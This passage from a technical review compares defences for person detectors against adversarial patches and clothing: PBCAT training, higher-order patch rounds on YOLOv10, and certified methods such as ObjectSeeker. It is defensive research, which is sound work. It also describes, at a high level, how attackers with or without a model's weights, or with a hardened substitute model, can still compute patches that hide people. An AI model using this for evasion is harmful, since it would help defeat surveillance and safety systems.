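One backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the attack adds little computation. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an existing method that trains on faint noise alone. Both methods started from a backbone that other researchers had already hardened against noise, and these times exclude that earlier work.

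The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for people. The attacker had the final weights and knew the defence. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for entire outfits. AdvTexture is made of repeating shapes, and AdvCaT is designed to look like ordinary camouflage.

| Defence | No patch | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
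| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT restored about two thirds of the AP lost to the 2019 patch and lowered AP on clean images by less than a point. Its advantage is greatest against adversarial clothing, where none of the ten tested defences without adversarial training exceeded 6%. PBCAT's training did not include such clothing.

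Training on patches alone, without adding faint noise or selecting small squares, left AP at 35.4% against the 2019 patch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8%, and selecting the squares raised it to 77.6%. Larger training patches did not help much and eventually did harm. Li and colleagues suspect these patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

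The gains vary between detectors. Against the 2019 patch, PBCAT raised the AP of the transformer DN-DETR from 2.4% to 56.3%, but raised the AP of the one-stage detector FCOS only from 53.9% to 58.0%. Li and colleagues did not test a YOLO model. They say that adversarial training of a detector needs a backbone hardened in advance, and that nobody has published one for the YOLO family. Many of the detectors used in cameras and patch experiments belong to that family.

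The only physical evidence is four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, supplied by the groups that developed those attacks. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames. But the clothes were not designed against PBCAT, so the videos do not test the detector against an attacker who has its hardened weights.

#### Secrecy after hardening

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who lack the hardened weights. A T-SEA patch computed on the ordinary Faster R-CNN reduced that model's AP to 31.7%, but the PBCAT version had an AP of 90.9% against the same patch. A company that hardens a public model this way therefore makes the public weights much less useful to an attacker.

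A better-informed attacker could harden a substitute model, since the code is public. Li and colleagues computed the 2019 patch on each of their three hardened detectors and tested each patch on all three. Average AP was 64% with patches computed on the detector under attack and 75% with patches computed on the other two. Keeping the weights secret therefore still preserved about 11 points of AP. These averages cover only three detectors, which share their training data and training method but have different architectures. The benefit might be smaller if the attacker also knew the architecture.

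### Higher-order patches

A developer who hardens a detector against today's patches must expect attackers to compute new ones on the hardened version. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this exchange with YOLOv10. They computed a first-order patch on the ordinary detector and retrained the detector on images containing it. They computed a second-order patch on the retrained model, and continued up to fifth-order models and sixth-order patches.

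They tried four versions of the training. Each round added either one or three new patches, and the detector trained on either the newest patches only or all patches so far. For testing, they computed patches that were not used in training. AP was 59% without a patch and 52% with plain grey squares. This AP is stricter than the one in the other tests because it averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

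When each training round used one new patch and no older ones, AP was on average 10 points lower with the test patches than with grey squares. With three new patches per round, each model got better at resisting the kind it had just trained on but was worse than its predecessor against the previous kind, so the detector was partly forgetting its earlier training. Including all the older patches in training solved this problem.

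Later models generally did better than earlier ones, but none of the four fully restored the performance measured with grey squares. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches.

This conclusion applies most directly to training on a small, fixed collection of patches. PBCAT instead computes new perturbations throughout training, adds noise and starts from a hardened backbone, none of which Bayer and colleagues did. Their result agrees with the failure of PBCAT's patch-only version. Differences in patch size may also have weakened their training, since the training patches were 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of a person's box and the test patches were 50% as wide. They advise caution because different settings could produce stronger patches. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to compute, which limited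 the number of rounds.

The exchange can also help attackers. Bayer and colleagues tested their patches on 21 ordinary YOLO models that had not been part of the exchange. When the detectors had trained on all earlier patches, later patches tended to transfer better, although the trend was uneven. An attacker without the target's weights could therefore harden a substitute detector for a few rounds and use the resulting patches. When the detectors had trained only on the newest patches, transfer weakened in later rounds.

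### What remains exposed when the weights are public

| Approach | What it assumes | What it costs | What an attacker with the weights can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | One patch of limited size | A second network, some false alarms | Hide uncertified objects, trigger alarms, create false objects |
| ObjectSeeker | One patch that leaves part of the object visible | Dozens to over a hundred detector runs per image | Hide uncertified objects, use several patches, create false objects |
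| PBCAT | Attacks similar enough to the training perturbations | Retraining the detector, a hardened backbone | Compute a new patch on the hardened weights and hide some people |

ObjectSeeker's certified recall of 21.5% for patches over VOC objects is a guaranteed minimum, while PBCAT's AP of 77.6% against the 2019 patch is the result against one method of computing patches. The higher figure therefore does not show that PBCAT is safer.

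An operator with enough computing power could combine ObjectSeeker with PBCAT, because ObjectSeeker works with any detector. The certified recall would need to be measured again, because it depends on how well the detector recognises half an object in an image without a patch, and PBCAT does not train for that. A developer could add half-masked images to the training set and check whether ObjectSeeker certifies more people.
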